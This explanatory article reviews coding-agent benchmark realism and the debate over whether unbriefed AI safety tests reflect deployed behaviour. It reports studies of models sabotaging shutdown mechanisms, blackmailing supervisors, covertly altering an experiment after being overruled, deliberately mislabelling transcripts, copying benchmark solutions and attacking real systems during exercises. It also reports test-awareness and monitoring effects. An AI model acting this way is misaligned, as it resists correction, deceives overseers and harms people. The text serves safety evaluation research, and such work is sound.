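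When the descriptions matched the sparse pattern of real requests, the success rate fell by 6.4 percentage points on average. The drop ranged from 4.0 points for MiniMax M3 to 8.0 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which went from 53.9% to 45.9%. It was larger for bug fixes (9.1 points) than for new features (3.7). The models' ranking also changed, with MiMo V2.5 Pro rising from fourth to second. A team that picks a model by its benchmark score might therefore not get the best one for short requests.

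The researchers tested four of the models further to see which details mattered. For bug fixes, stating what the software should do added 8.0 points on average, a significant difference for all four models. Removing the reproduction steps, environment details and other extras made no measurable difference. For new features, explaining the purpose added 3.4 points on average, but the effect was significant for only one model. The casual style had no consistent effect.

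One would expect this if agents can find some kinds of information themselves. Suppose the sales manager reports that the export crashes when a quarter has no sales. The agent can reproduce the crash by running the export on an empty quarter, and look up which software versions the project uses. But it can't tell from the crash whether the manager wants an empty file or a message that there is nothing to export. The manager could say which in one sentence, but only about one bug report in twenty contains such a sentence.

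Agents may have lost some of these points because the hidden tests are stricter than real users. For example, an agent that produces a message when the test expects an empty file fails the task, though a real user might accept either. A user who did mind could say so, and the agent would fix it in the next turn. So the 6.4 points may overstate how much users lose by writing short requests.

Other features of the experiment could make the loss look too small. Some SWE-bench Pro tasks come with a list of function names and their inputs, which few real users would provide, and the agent received this list even with the sparse descriptions. The study also left out the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Opus 5. They might be better at working out what the user wants, but they might also lose more points, as models with higher scores generally did.

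### Descriptions that omit what the tests require

A benchmark's task description can be much fuller than a real request and still omit something the agent needs to pass. This has been a problem since the original SWE-bench, which was built from bug reports and feature requests in open-source projects and used the projects' own tests to check agents' solutions. In 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* reported that many of the descriptions were too vague to show what a correct solution was, and that some tests could reject correct solutions.

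SWE-bench Verified was OpenAI's attempt to fix this. According to Kim and colleagues, 93 professional developers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks and removed those with unclear descriptions or unsuitable tests, leaving 500. So the most widely used version of the benchmark has fuller descriptions than real requests partly because people selected its tasks for clarity.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, considers the setup of SWE-bench Verified realistic because the model gets what a maintainer of the project would see, namely the code before the fix and the report of the problem. But a maintainer also remembers why the team chose the current design and what it decided the last time somebody reported a similar problem. The model gets this information only if somebody wrote it down in the code or the report.

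SWE-bench Pro addresses this by giving agents more detail. Each task has a separate list of requirements, which states the behaviour that the hidden tests will check without giving away the solution. Some tasks also include the list of function names mentioned above, so that an agent doesn't fail for choosing a different name. These additions make the tasks fairer but less like normal requests, because a user who could list every behaviour the tests check would already have done much of the work of specifying the software.

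In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks as suspicious. Investigating agents and a researcher judged 200 of those broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Experienced software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

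OpenAI found four main kinds of fault, three of which make scores too low. Some descriptions omit a requirement that the tests enforce and that an agent couldn't reasonably infer. Some tests require details that the description never mentions. Other descriptions are misleading. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description specifies one space but the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the description fails. The fourth kind makes scores too high, because the tests are so weak that an incomplete solution can pass.

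The engineers and the agents disagreed most about weak tests. The engineers named them as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1%. A separate audit by one person, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, concluded that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable because they were ambiguous or their tests were too narrow. Its author thinks such tasks measure whether a model can "read maintainers' minds" or has memorised their code.

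The best models' scores support the idea that memory or copying plays some part. With 30% of the tasks broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score 70%. The highest score OpenAI reports is 80.3%, so that model must have passed a good number of the broken tasks too. Weak tests explain some of these passes, and in other cases the model may have already known the answer or found it. According to The Decoder, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings in June 2026 because some models had copied the solution from the project's history.

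OpenAI attributes the faults to how the tasks were created. Developers wrote the reports, code and tests for each other, often over a long discussion, and the three don't always match. Anyone in that discussion could have asked about missing details. The benchmark keeps only the opening report and the final tests, so an agent may have to guess what people agreed on in between.

### When the requirements arrive one at a time

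Raghavendra and colleagues added a simulated user to 75 tasks with complex instructions, taken from SWE-bench Pro and two other benchmarks. Only the simulated user gets the full requirements at the start. It gives the agent a brief, vague request, then reviews the agent's plan, inspects the code after each revision, and adds or corrects requirements one at a time until the agent has them all. The researchers modelled its manner on a common type of user in SWE-chat, the expert who writes short messages and is particular about details.

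The hidden tests stayed the same, so the researchers could compare the results with those of agents that got all the requirements in writing at the start. They also ran a version in which the user explained the requirements when the agent asked, rather than holding them back for later.

| Model | Everything in writing at the start | Forthcoming user | Requirements revealed gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
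| Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 29.3% | 26.7% |
| GPT 5.5 | 48.0% | 29.3% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 13.3% | 14.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 25.3% | 18.8% |

Revealing the requirements gradually cut the success rates of the two strongest models by about half. The weaker models lost less, and the difference for Sonnet 4.6 is small enough that it could be due to chance. The figures in the last column are averages of two runs, each with a different model playing the user. The other columns come from single runs.

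Gradual disclosure can't fully explain the drop, because success also fell sharply with the forthcoming user. When the same model played both kinds of user, Opus 4.8 scored 29.3% with the forthcoming one and 22.7% with the one who held requirements back. For both of the strongest models, about four fifths of the drop was already present when they had to get the requirements by talking with a forthcoming user.

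One possible reason is that a simulated user drops details the tests depend on when it retells a long specification in its own words. Raghavendra and colleagues used a model to label the causes of 287 failures. About 12% of the labels were for requirements the user had never mentioned, which the researchers treat as a fault in the benchmark. Technical mistakes and forgotten requirements each made up about a third. Another 14% were for cases where the agent misunderstood a requirement or made a bad assumption when it could have asked.

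Most of these failures, then, happened after the agent had received the information. According to a scoring model, Opus 4.8, GPT 5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 eventually addressed over 90% of the goals on average, but they passed the hidden tests in only about a fifth to a quarter of their attempts. This fits the finding that agents lose track of instructions over long sessions. Changing finished work also gives an agent more chances to break something.

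The result is good evidence for writing down requirements that one already knows. Opus 4.8 solved half the tasks at a cost of $5.09 per attempt when it had everything in writing at the start, but only about a quarter at $11.80 per attempt when the user gave the requirements gradually. However, the comparison relies on a complete specification prepared for a benchmark, and the developer in the database session may not have had one.

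Real users also seem more satisfied than these scores suggest. Baumann and colleagues had a language model rate the success of each SWE-chat session from 0 to 100, and 87.5% of sessions scored 50 or more. The tasks were probably easier than the benchmark's, users don't run hidden tests, and the collection leaves out sessions in which the user gave up and threw the work away. Even so, a 25% success rate on difficult tasks chosen for their layered requirements is weak evidence of how often ordinary sessions fail.

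### Which complaint applies to which benchmark

| Benchmark | How the description compares with a real first request | What a deployed agent might have in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Original SWE-bench | Usually fuller, though many omit something the tests require | A user, and the team's knowledge of the project |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fuller, and selected for clarity | The same |
| SWE-bench Pro | Fuller, with added requirements; about 30% of tasks are broken | The same |
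| CtxBench | Much fuller, because an agent wrote it from the finished code | A user |
| RealSWE | About the same as what users type | A user, and any plan or instruction file |
| SWE-Interact | Vague at first, then detailed by the end | A real user, who may accept more than one solution |

SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and CtxBench do give agents unusually full descriptions. The best estimate, from RealSWE, is that this raises scores on the first two by about six points for models below the frontier. That is much less than the difference between 88% and 7% might suggest, probably because agents can find much of what users leave out.

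Most of these benchmarks also leave out context that agents usually have, but how much this matters depends on what is missing. Leaving out instruction files seems to matter little when the description is already clear, as it was in CtxBench. The absence of a user matters more, especially when the description is incomplete. In TiGanEval, agents completed far more tasks once the owner had complained about what was wrong.

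RealSWE therefore corrects only one of the two distortions. Its agents get requests as sparse as those real users type, but they can't ask what the user meant, and the user can't object to the result. An agent's score reflects the quality of its first attempt more than what a user would have at the end of a session. HiL-Bench gives the agent someone to ask, but its tasks were chosen to make asking necessary.

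Tests outside the SWE-bench family can have the same limitation. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic points out that METR's setting involves no human interaction and no real consequences, whereas in everyday use Claude stops to ask for feedback and users interrupt it. Only one turn in a thousand in Claude Code lasted longer than about 42 minutes. That figure is how long the agent ran, while METR's is how long a person would need, so the two are not directly comparable.

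A more realistic benchmark would start with real user messages, keep the project's instruction files and any plan the user approved, and let the agent ask questions. It would also have to accept any result that the user would have accepted, which is difficult to test automatically. Baumann and colleagues mention a new benchmark, SWE-Together, that turns SWE-chat sessions into multi-turn tasks with a simulated user. SWE-Together comes closer to how people work with agents, but SWE-chat covers only developers who publish their sessions, and developers at a bank or a hospital may brief their agents quite differently. About 16% of the sessions also come from the repository of the company that makes the logging tool. RealSWE, SWE-Interact and the session analysis by Liu and colleagues also draw on SWE-chat, so they would share any bias it has.

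## Whether safety tests without a briefing show how deployed agents behave

The results of safety tests also depend on how much context the agent gets. In a safety test, researchers put an agent in a situation where it could do harm, for instance by disabling its shutdown mechanism, and count how often it does. Some of the best-known tests give the agent two conflicting instructions, little information about its surroundings and nobody to ask.

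Critics think that safety tests without a briefing produce the failures they report. Suppose a manager asks a new employee to finish a list of problems, and a notice then says the computer will switch off halfway through. An employee who saved the work first, or postponed the shutdown, would probably be trying to do the job. A deployed agent usually has a system prompt, and often an instruction file and a user who can settle the matter. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a Google DeepMind paper, criticizes most tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, for using extreme and unrealistic situations. A model that faces imminent shutdown and has no harmless option may misbehave because it is playing a role or following an instruction too eagerly.

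Defenders reply that many real agents get a sentence or two of instructions and then run all night unsupervised. They add that safety tests are supposed to cover rare conditions, because an agent that runs millions of times will encounter them, and that whether an agent lets people turn it off shouldn't depend on somebody having written the right sentence beforehand. The Google DeepMind team accepts part of this. When a reader asked how much of the misbehaviour came from particular trigger phrases, one of the researchers replied that such sensitivity is a form of misalignment, and that people won't avoid every trigger phrase.

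### The shutdown experiment

The two sides argued most directly over an experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave models simple maths problems to solve in sequence. Partway through, the models received a message that the computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs and carried on with the problems.

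The researchers then added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". Three OpenAI models still sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in some runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. Grok 3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus faced the same conflicting instructions but never resisted, with or without the added instruction, so the conflict didn't force a model to resist.

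Commenters objected that the models still hadn't been told which of their two instructions took priority. Schlatter and his co-authors responded by testing four clearer wordings. The mildest told the model to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task", and the strongest said this instruction took priority over all others. Clearer wording reduced resistance but often didn't end it. Codex-mini prevented the shutdown in 47% of tests even when told to allow it with the task unfinished. Moving the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt made resistance more common, although OpenAI trains its models to give the system prompt priority.

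One reader of the post got much better results with a different rewrite of the prompt. It described the job as a scoring scheme in which the model earned points for the user's task until a shutdown notice arrived, and after that only for shutting down. The reader also removed some confusing uses of the word "task". In 100 runs each, o3 and o4-mini never avoided shutdown and codex-mini did so once. The reader had refined the prompt on two of these models, so it may work less well elsewhere. The reader also wasn't happy that a plain order had to be reworded this way.

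### Google DeepMind's reply

Researchers at Google DeepMind built a similar test and read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning to find out why it resisted. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, they report that whenever the model failed to comply after an advance warning, it had written that it needed to complete its task or save its progress. They then changed the instructions and ran each version 1,000 times.

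| What the instructions said | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the message arrived | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Complying comes before every other instruction, and this is how to do it | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| The original task, with the shutdown only after the answers are in | 100% |

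With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs, even when the message announced their replacement.

Google DeepMind counted any action other than immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to hand in the answers early, so the 7% in the first row doesn't mean that the model sabotaged the other 93% of runs. This difference in counting probably explains why Palisade, which counted only successful sabotage, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied when told to, while Google DeepMind found that it complied in 84% of runs.

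The researchers conclude that the model was confused about priorities and that the experiment gives little evidence of a drive to survive. They describe the danger as accidents in which neither the user nor the model intends harm. This reading is reasonable, but the researchers wrote the clarified instructions after seeing how the model went wrong. They even told it to keep requesting the next problem, because it sometimes thought that complying meant stopping altogether, and few people would include that instruction in a briefing before the first failure.

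Google DeepMind also tried Palisade's clearer wordings in its test and found that they worked less well than its own, though both teams' instructions seemed unmistakable. Anyone who relies on such an instruction would have to test it on the model in question.

### Palisade's later tests

Palisade later repeated the experiment with thirteen models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), a philosophical paper on whether AI systems would be hard to turn off, reports the results. With no instruction about shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. Asking the models to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the request specified that it applied even if the task was unfinished, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. Giving the request priority over any other instruction reduced this to 2%.

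Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* gives a very different result for Grok 4, a rise from 93% to 97% under stricter wording. The two accounts may describe different versions of the test. For example, one version may have put the instruction in the system prompt, which could explain the rise because moving it there had increased resistance in the first experiment.

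Thorstad thinks the results are weak evidence about whether people could stop an AI system from causing a catastrophe. The test involved no serious harm, it was a single task, and most of the resistance to shutdown after clearer instructions came from one model. He also cites Google DeepMind's clarified instructions, which ended the resistance. But Google DeepMind tested those on Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini, not on Grok 4, the model that resisted most persistently. BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week replication, suggests testing next whether more pressure or a different shutdown mechanism brings the resistance back when the instructions remain unambiguous.

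In the experiments, a clear order of priorities prevented most shutdown resistance in these models. People still disagree about what the resistance means. A critic commenting on Google DeepMind's post pointed out that a shutdown would interfere with almost any task, so an agent that resists for that reason will find many other unwanted actions useful too. Prompts can forbid such actions only one at a time. One of the researchers replied that the agent's effort to finish its current task explains everything they saw, and that a broader drive to survive is possible but not needed to explain it.

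Someone deploying an agent has reason to care about both points. An agent that disables its off switch does the same damage whatever its motive, but the motive affects what it is likely to do next. An agent only trying to finish its task should stop resisting shutdown once the task is over, as all three of Google DeepMind's models did.

### Blackmail under pressure

In June 2025 Anthropic published a larger set of experiments on what it called agentic misalignment, in which models took harmful actions to reach a goal or avoid replacement. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) describes tests in simulated companies, where the model controlled an email account and the system prompt gave it a strong goal. In the best-known case, the emails revealed that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude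 Opus 4 tried to blackmail the supervisor in 96% of runs.

*Agentic misalignment* (2025), an account by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that instructions such as "do not blackmail" in the system prompt reduced the harmful behaviour but did not eliminate it. *Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving and they blackmailed executives* reports that when Anthropic's researchers removed the threats to the model and to its goal, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception.

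The blog post *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* extends Google DeepMind's explanation to these experiments, but the explanation fits them less well than it fits the maths test. The user in the maths test had made two conflicting requests, whereas nobody in the blackmail test had asked for anything that required a threat, and a model told not to blackmail anyone has little left to misinterpret. The system prompt may still have put too much emphasis on the goal. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, describes a March 2026 Google DeepMind study which found that the earlier results came largely from prompts stressing the importance of achieving the goal. Without that language, the risk of scheming or sabotage fell to almost nothing, and companies' real prompts almost never contained such language.

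This is probably the critics' best evidence, because it compares the test with what people actually write. But the same article reports a University of California study whose prompts didn't stress the goal either. The researchers asked a model to do a job, such as grading another model, that would lead to the other model's shutdown. All seven models they tested tried to prevent the shutdown to some extent. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the other model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of runs if the two had worked well together before.

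Those figures are for protecting another model. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, when alone, interfered with its own shutdown in only 2.3% of runs. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rate was 1% alone and 31% with another model present. The models got the background from documents they read during the task, and it made them behave worse. So adding context to a test doesn't always make the agent look safer.

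### What has changed since 2025

*From 8B to Frontier*, a 2026 forum post, repeated the blackmail test on 22 models, usually with 100 runs in each condition. One condition added "do not jeopardize human safety" to the system prompt.

| Model | Blackmail without the added line | With it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94% | 73% |
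| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 85% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 72% | 74% |
| Five newer models (Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and 5.4) | 0–1% | 0–1% |

The newer OpenAI and Anthropic models hardly ever blackmailed anyone, even when told in the system prompt that no human would review their actions. This supports the defenders' view that safe behavior needn't depend on the briefing. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, another newer model, still blackmailed in 95% of runs without a safety instruction.

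For the models in between, one line made either a very large difference or almost none. The line is less explicit than a ban on blackmail, because a model could threaten to reveal an affair without endangering anyone's physical safety. That may be why it worked better for DeepSeek V4 Pro in a test where a man's life was at risk. Harmful behaviour in that test fell from 91% to between 10% and 13%. However, this explanation doesn't account for the fall in leaking confidential documents, from 54% to 12%.

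A briefing can also make an agent behave worse. Another condition told models that all strategies were acceptable, including the use of personal information about the people involved. In an earlier round of the same research, this kind of permission raised the blackmail rate of a small model, Ministral 8B, from 18% to 68%. A manager who writes "do whatever it takes" may give an agent similar permission, presumably without meaning to allow blackmail.

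*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of its own improvement, traces the behaviour mainly to gaps in safety training, which at the time of Claude 4 consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. Given tools and a dramatic scenario, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the start of a story and behaved as AI systems in stories often do. This explains why an artificial test could set off the behaviour, but the gap in training was real and might have mattered in other unfamiliar situations.

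The researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in scenarios similar to the tests. This reduced the rate of harmful behaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the reasons for the good behaviour reduced it to about 3%. But training on test-like scenarios didn't improve the model's results on separate safety measures. Such training can therefore make the tests less able to detect a problem.

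Anthropic trained only two released models on such scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. According to the Jerusalem Post, the company says its models have had perfect scores on the agentic misalignment tests since Haiku 4.5. For the two models trained on such scenarios, a perfect score may be weak evidence of how they behave in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5, despite a blackmail rate near zero, misbehaved more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from Sonnet 4.5's training.

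### Failures that clearer instructions didn't remove

Some of the team behind the 2025 experiments later looked for new failures. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional research project in which the agent had plenty of background, including access to two months of project history and its colleagues' messages. The agent had twice objected to an experiment, and the project lead had told it that the decision was final. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment in 11 of 20 runs and openly interfered in eight more.

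Ambiguity doesn't explain this well. The agent knew what its colleagues wanted and had already used a legitimate way to object. Among the other eleven models, only Kimi K2.6 made a covert change, in one of 20 runs. Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, held up or changed the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs and told the team what it had done.

These rates don't predict how often agents sabotage real projects, because the researchers were searching for failures. They kept adjusting this scenario while testing it on a few models, especially Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The dramatic details might have affected Gemini's behaviour too, even though its orders were clear.

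Another of their experiments comes closer to separating the wording from the motive. A model had to label transcripts by whether another model had followed its instructions. The correct label was always "non-compliant", because the other model had refused on ethical grounds. According to the prompt, transcripts with this label would be used to discourage the same behaviour in future models. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 attempts.

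When the researchers defined the labels more precisely, so that even a justified refusal counted as non-compliant, wrong labels fell to 6.7% of attempts. The clearer definition mostly replaced false labels with refusals to label. The model returned no valid label in 75.6% of attempts, mostly because it declined to give one, and a correct label in only about 18%. That is a big improvement for anyone relying on the labels, because they can see when the model has refused but not when a label is false.

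The researchers also kept the looser definition and gave the models an official option to decline. Mythos Preview then mislabelled 4.4% of the transcripts, Opus 4.8 16.7% and Sonnet 4.6 26.7%. The Claude models mostly declined and never gave the correct label. A safety test without this option would have counted many of those refusals as deception. But the models that still gave false labels could have declined, so the lack of a harmless option wasn't the whole explanation.

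### A briefing that was wrong

In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026, the models had received a clear but false briefing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model had to break into fictional systems to find a hidden piece of information. The prompt stated that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, and it set no limits on where the model could look. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that supplied the exercises, the models did have internet access, and they broke into the real systems of three organisations.

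Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found the incidents in six of them. The six runs involved three models, and each model reacted differently to signs that the targets were real.

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company's systems, and carried on. In two of the runs it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Harmful software that it published ran on 15 real systems.
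- An unreleased research model attacked a real application, later worked out that the target had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped.

Anthropic says that a prompt explaining which systems were in and out of bounds would likely have kept the models off the internet. It sees the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, since the models were doing the task they were given. The false statement about the internet explains how the attacks began, but it explains less well why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising a real company. Anthropic itself regards the lengths to which Mythos 5 went as a fault to correct in training.

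A question might not have helped much either. Neither Anthropic nor its partner knew about the open connection, so if a model had only asked whether this was a simulation, they would probably have said yes. The model would have had to show them the evidence that made it doubt this. A test of how agents use briefings should therefore include a briefing with a false statement and check whether the agent reports the contradiction.

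Anthropic acknowledges that six runs out of 141,006 are too few to compare the models. The models also ran without the monitoring and filters that protect the public versions, so the incidents don't show how a customer's agent would have behaved. The company said it was discussing an independent review with METR.

### When the agent suspects a test

Mythos 5 attacked real systems because it believed it was in a test. Safety test results are also hard to interpret when an agent suspects it is being tested. If a longer briefing reduces harmful behaviour, the agent may have learned what people want or may have realised that somebody is watching for misbehaviour.

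In *From 8B to Frontier*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the blackmail scenario as a test in all 100 runs. Its score of zero may therefore reflect good values, skill at spotting tests, or both. Schlatter and his co-authors note that in Anthropic's 2025 experiments, models protected themselves more often when they wrote that they believed the situation was real.

Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that a Gemini model usually acts more safely when it recognises a test, but sometimes concludes that the test measures its ability to deceive and that it should pass. Details of the scenario can encourage this. In one scenario, a Gemini model sabotaged its work in 6.2% of runs while summarising a budget that recommended replacing the model. Removing a sentence about wiping the model reduced the rate to 0.2%. Removing the descriptions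 of the agent as powerful and of its surroundings as a "sandboxed environment" reduced it further. The threat of wiping gave the model a reason to misbehave and also made the scenario look staged, so removing it may have reduced sabotage through either effect.

Google DeepMind's shutdown results show how much the two explanations can overlap. Among the runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't comply at once, it wondered whether the shutdown message was part of a puzzle in 33% when it had no warning, and in 89% when the instructions had warned it. At first sight, the warning seems to have made the model more suspicious. But there were far fewer failures with the warning, as the arithmetic shows:

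| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| All runs that failed to comply at once | 93% | 16% |
| Failed, and suspected a puzzle | 0.93 × 0.33 = 31% | 0.16 × 0.89 = 14% |
| Failed, and voiced no such suspicion | 0.93 × 0.67 = 62% | 0.16 × 0.11 = 2% |

The warning nearly ended the failures in which the model apparently took the message at face value, but only halved those in which it suspected a puzzle. This supports the view that the instruction itself caused most of the drop in failures. It isn't proof, because the researchers didn't publish how often the model suspected a puzzle in runs where it complied, and a model can suspect a test without writing that down.

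Discarding the runs in which the agent mentions a test is also not enough. In the altered experiment described by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro stated a suspicion of being tested in 12 of 20 runs. It secretly interfered in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight. Twenty runs are too few to read much into the difference, and the agent may have suspected a test in some of the other eight without saying so.

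### A fairer test

A fair test would keep the scenario, tools and temptation the same and change only the briefing and whether the agent can ask questions. It would run each agent under six conditions, with no briefing, a typical briefing and a careful one, each with and without someone to answer questions.

*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) shows that it is practical to vary one thing at a time. Its 400 scenarios separately change the agent's long-term goal, the pressure on it, any hints about how to reach the goal, and the monitoring. A stated long-term goal increased scheming most, and monitoring only the agent's actions sometimes increased it too. But the researchers kept a scenario only if at least one model had schemed in it, so their rates can't show how common scheming is in ordinary use. People also rated 40 of the scenarios for realism, and the lowest score reported,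 2.70 out of 4, was for whether the agent could actually complete the task. An impossible task puts pressure on the agent that the designers didn't intend.

The typical briefing should come from real deployments. Researchers could collect system prompts and instruction files from companies that use agents for similar work, remove confidential details, and use several of them. If companies seldom tell their agents that the goal matters above all else, the typical briefing should leave that instruction out.

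The careful briefing should be written by someone who knows the job but hasn't seen how models fail in the scenario. Otherwise it will contain the sentence that solves the problem, as Google DeepMind's clarified instructions did. Several people should each write one, because small changes in wording can have large effects. Grok 4's shutdown resistance ranged from 2% to 72% across three requests that most people would read in much the same way.

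In the conditions where the agent can ask questions, the person answering should know what a real supervisor would know and be able to say "I don't know". The agent should also be able to decline the task. Researchers should record harmful actions separately from questions and refusals, since an agent that refuses everything is safe but useless. They should also count the questions that the briefing had already answered.

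To check for suspicion, researchers could give a model pairs of transcripts, one from the test and one from ordinary use, and measure how often it picks out the test. The Google DeepMind team regards this rate as an upper limit on how often an agent would recognize the test, because a model that knows one of the two is a test has an easier job than an agent in the middle of a task. The comparison would still show whether the careful briefing looks more artificial than the typical one. If it does, the researchers should rewrite it before comparing the results. Using real projects would also help. For a second set of tests, the same team used its company's own code and tasks that already gave the model a chance to weaken a safeguard, so the team didn't have to plant anything suspicious.

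The overall rate would then be a weighted average:

F = Σ w × f

Here f is the share of runs with a harmful action in one condition, w is the share of real sessions that resemble that condition, and the sum covers all six conditions. The following rates are invented. In each row, the agent has someone to ask in half of the sessions.

| Briefing | Share of sessions | Harmful with nobody to ask | Harmful with someone to ask |
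|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Typical | 80% | 2% | 1% |
| Careful | 10% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The average rates for the three rows are 14%, 1.5% and 0.15%, so F = 0.1 × 14% + 0.8 × 1.5% + 0.1 × 0.15%, or about 2.6%. Testing only the first condition would give 20%, nearly eight times as much, so the critics would be right that this misrepresents ordinary use. But the defenders would be right that someone needs to test agents without a briefing, because the tenth of sessions that had none would account for more than half of the harmful ones. Researchers should publish all six rates as well as the average, particularly if the harm could be severe.

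The weights would be hard to get. Coding sessions provide some evidence of how much context users give, but much less is known about agents that manage email or run servers. Companies could measure this from their own logs without publishing the contents. Until they do, researchers can calculate F for several plausible sets of weights and see how much it changes.

Rare harm also takes many runs to measure. If an agent does nothing harmful in 20 independent runs, its true rate of harm could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 100 harmless runs the upper limit is about 3%, and with 1,000 it is about 0.3%. Google DeepMind's perfect result over 1,000 runs is therefore much stronger evidence than a perfect result over 20, but an agent that a company starts a million times a year could still fail up to 3,000 times.
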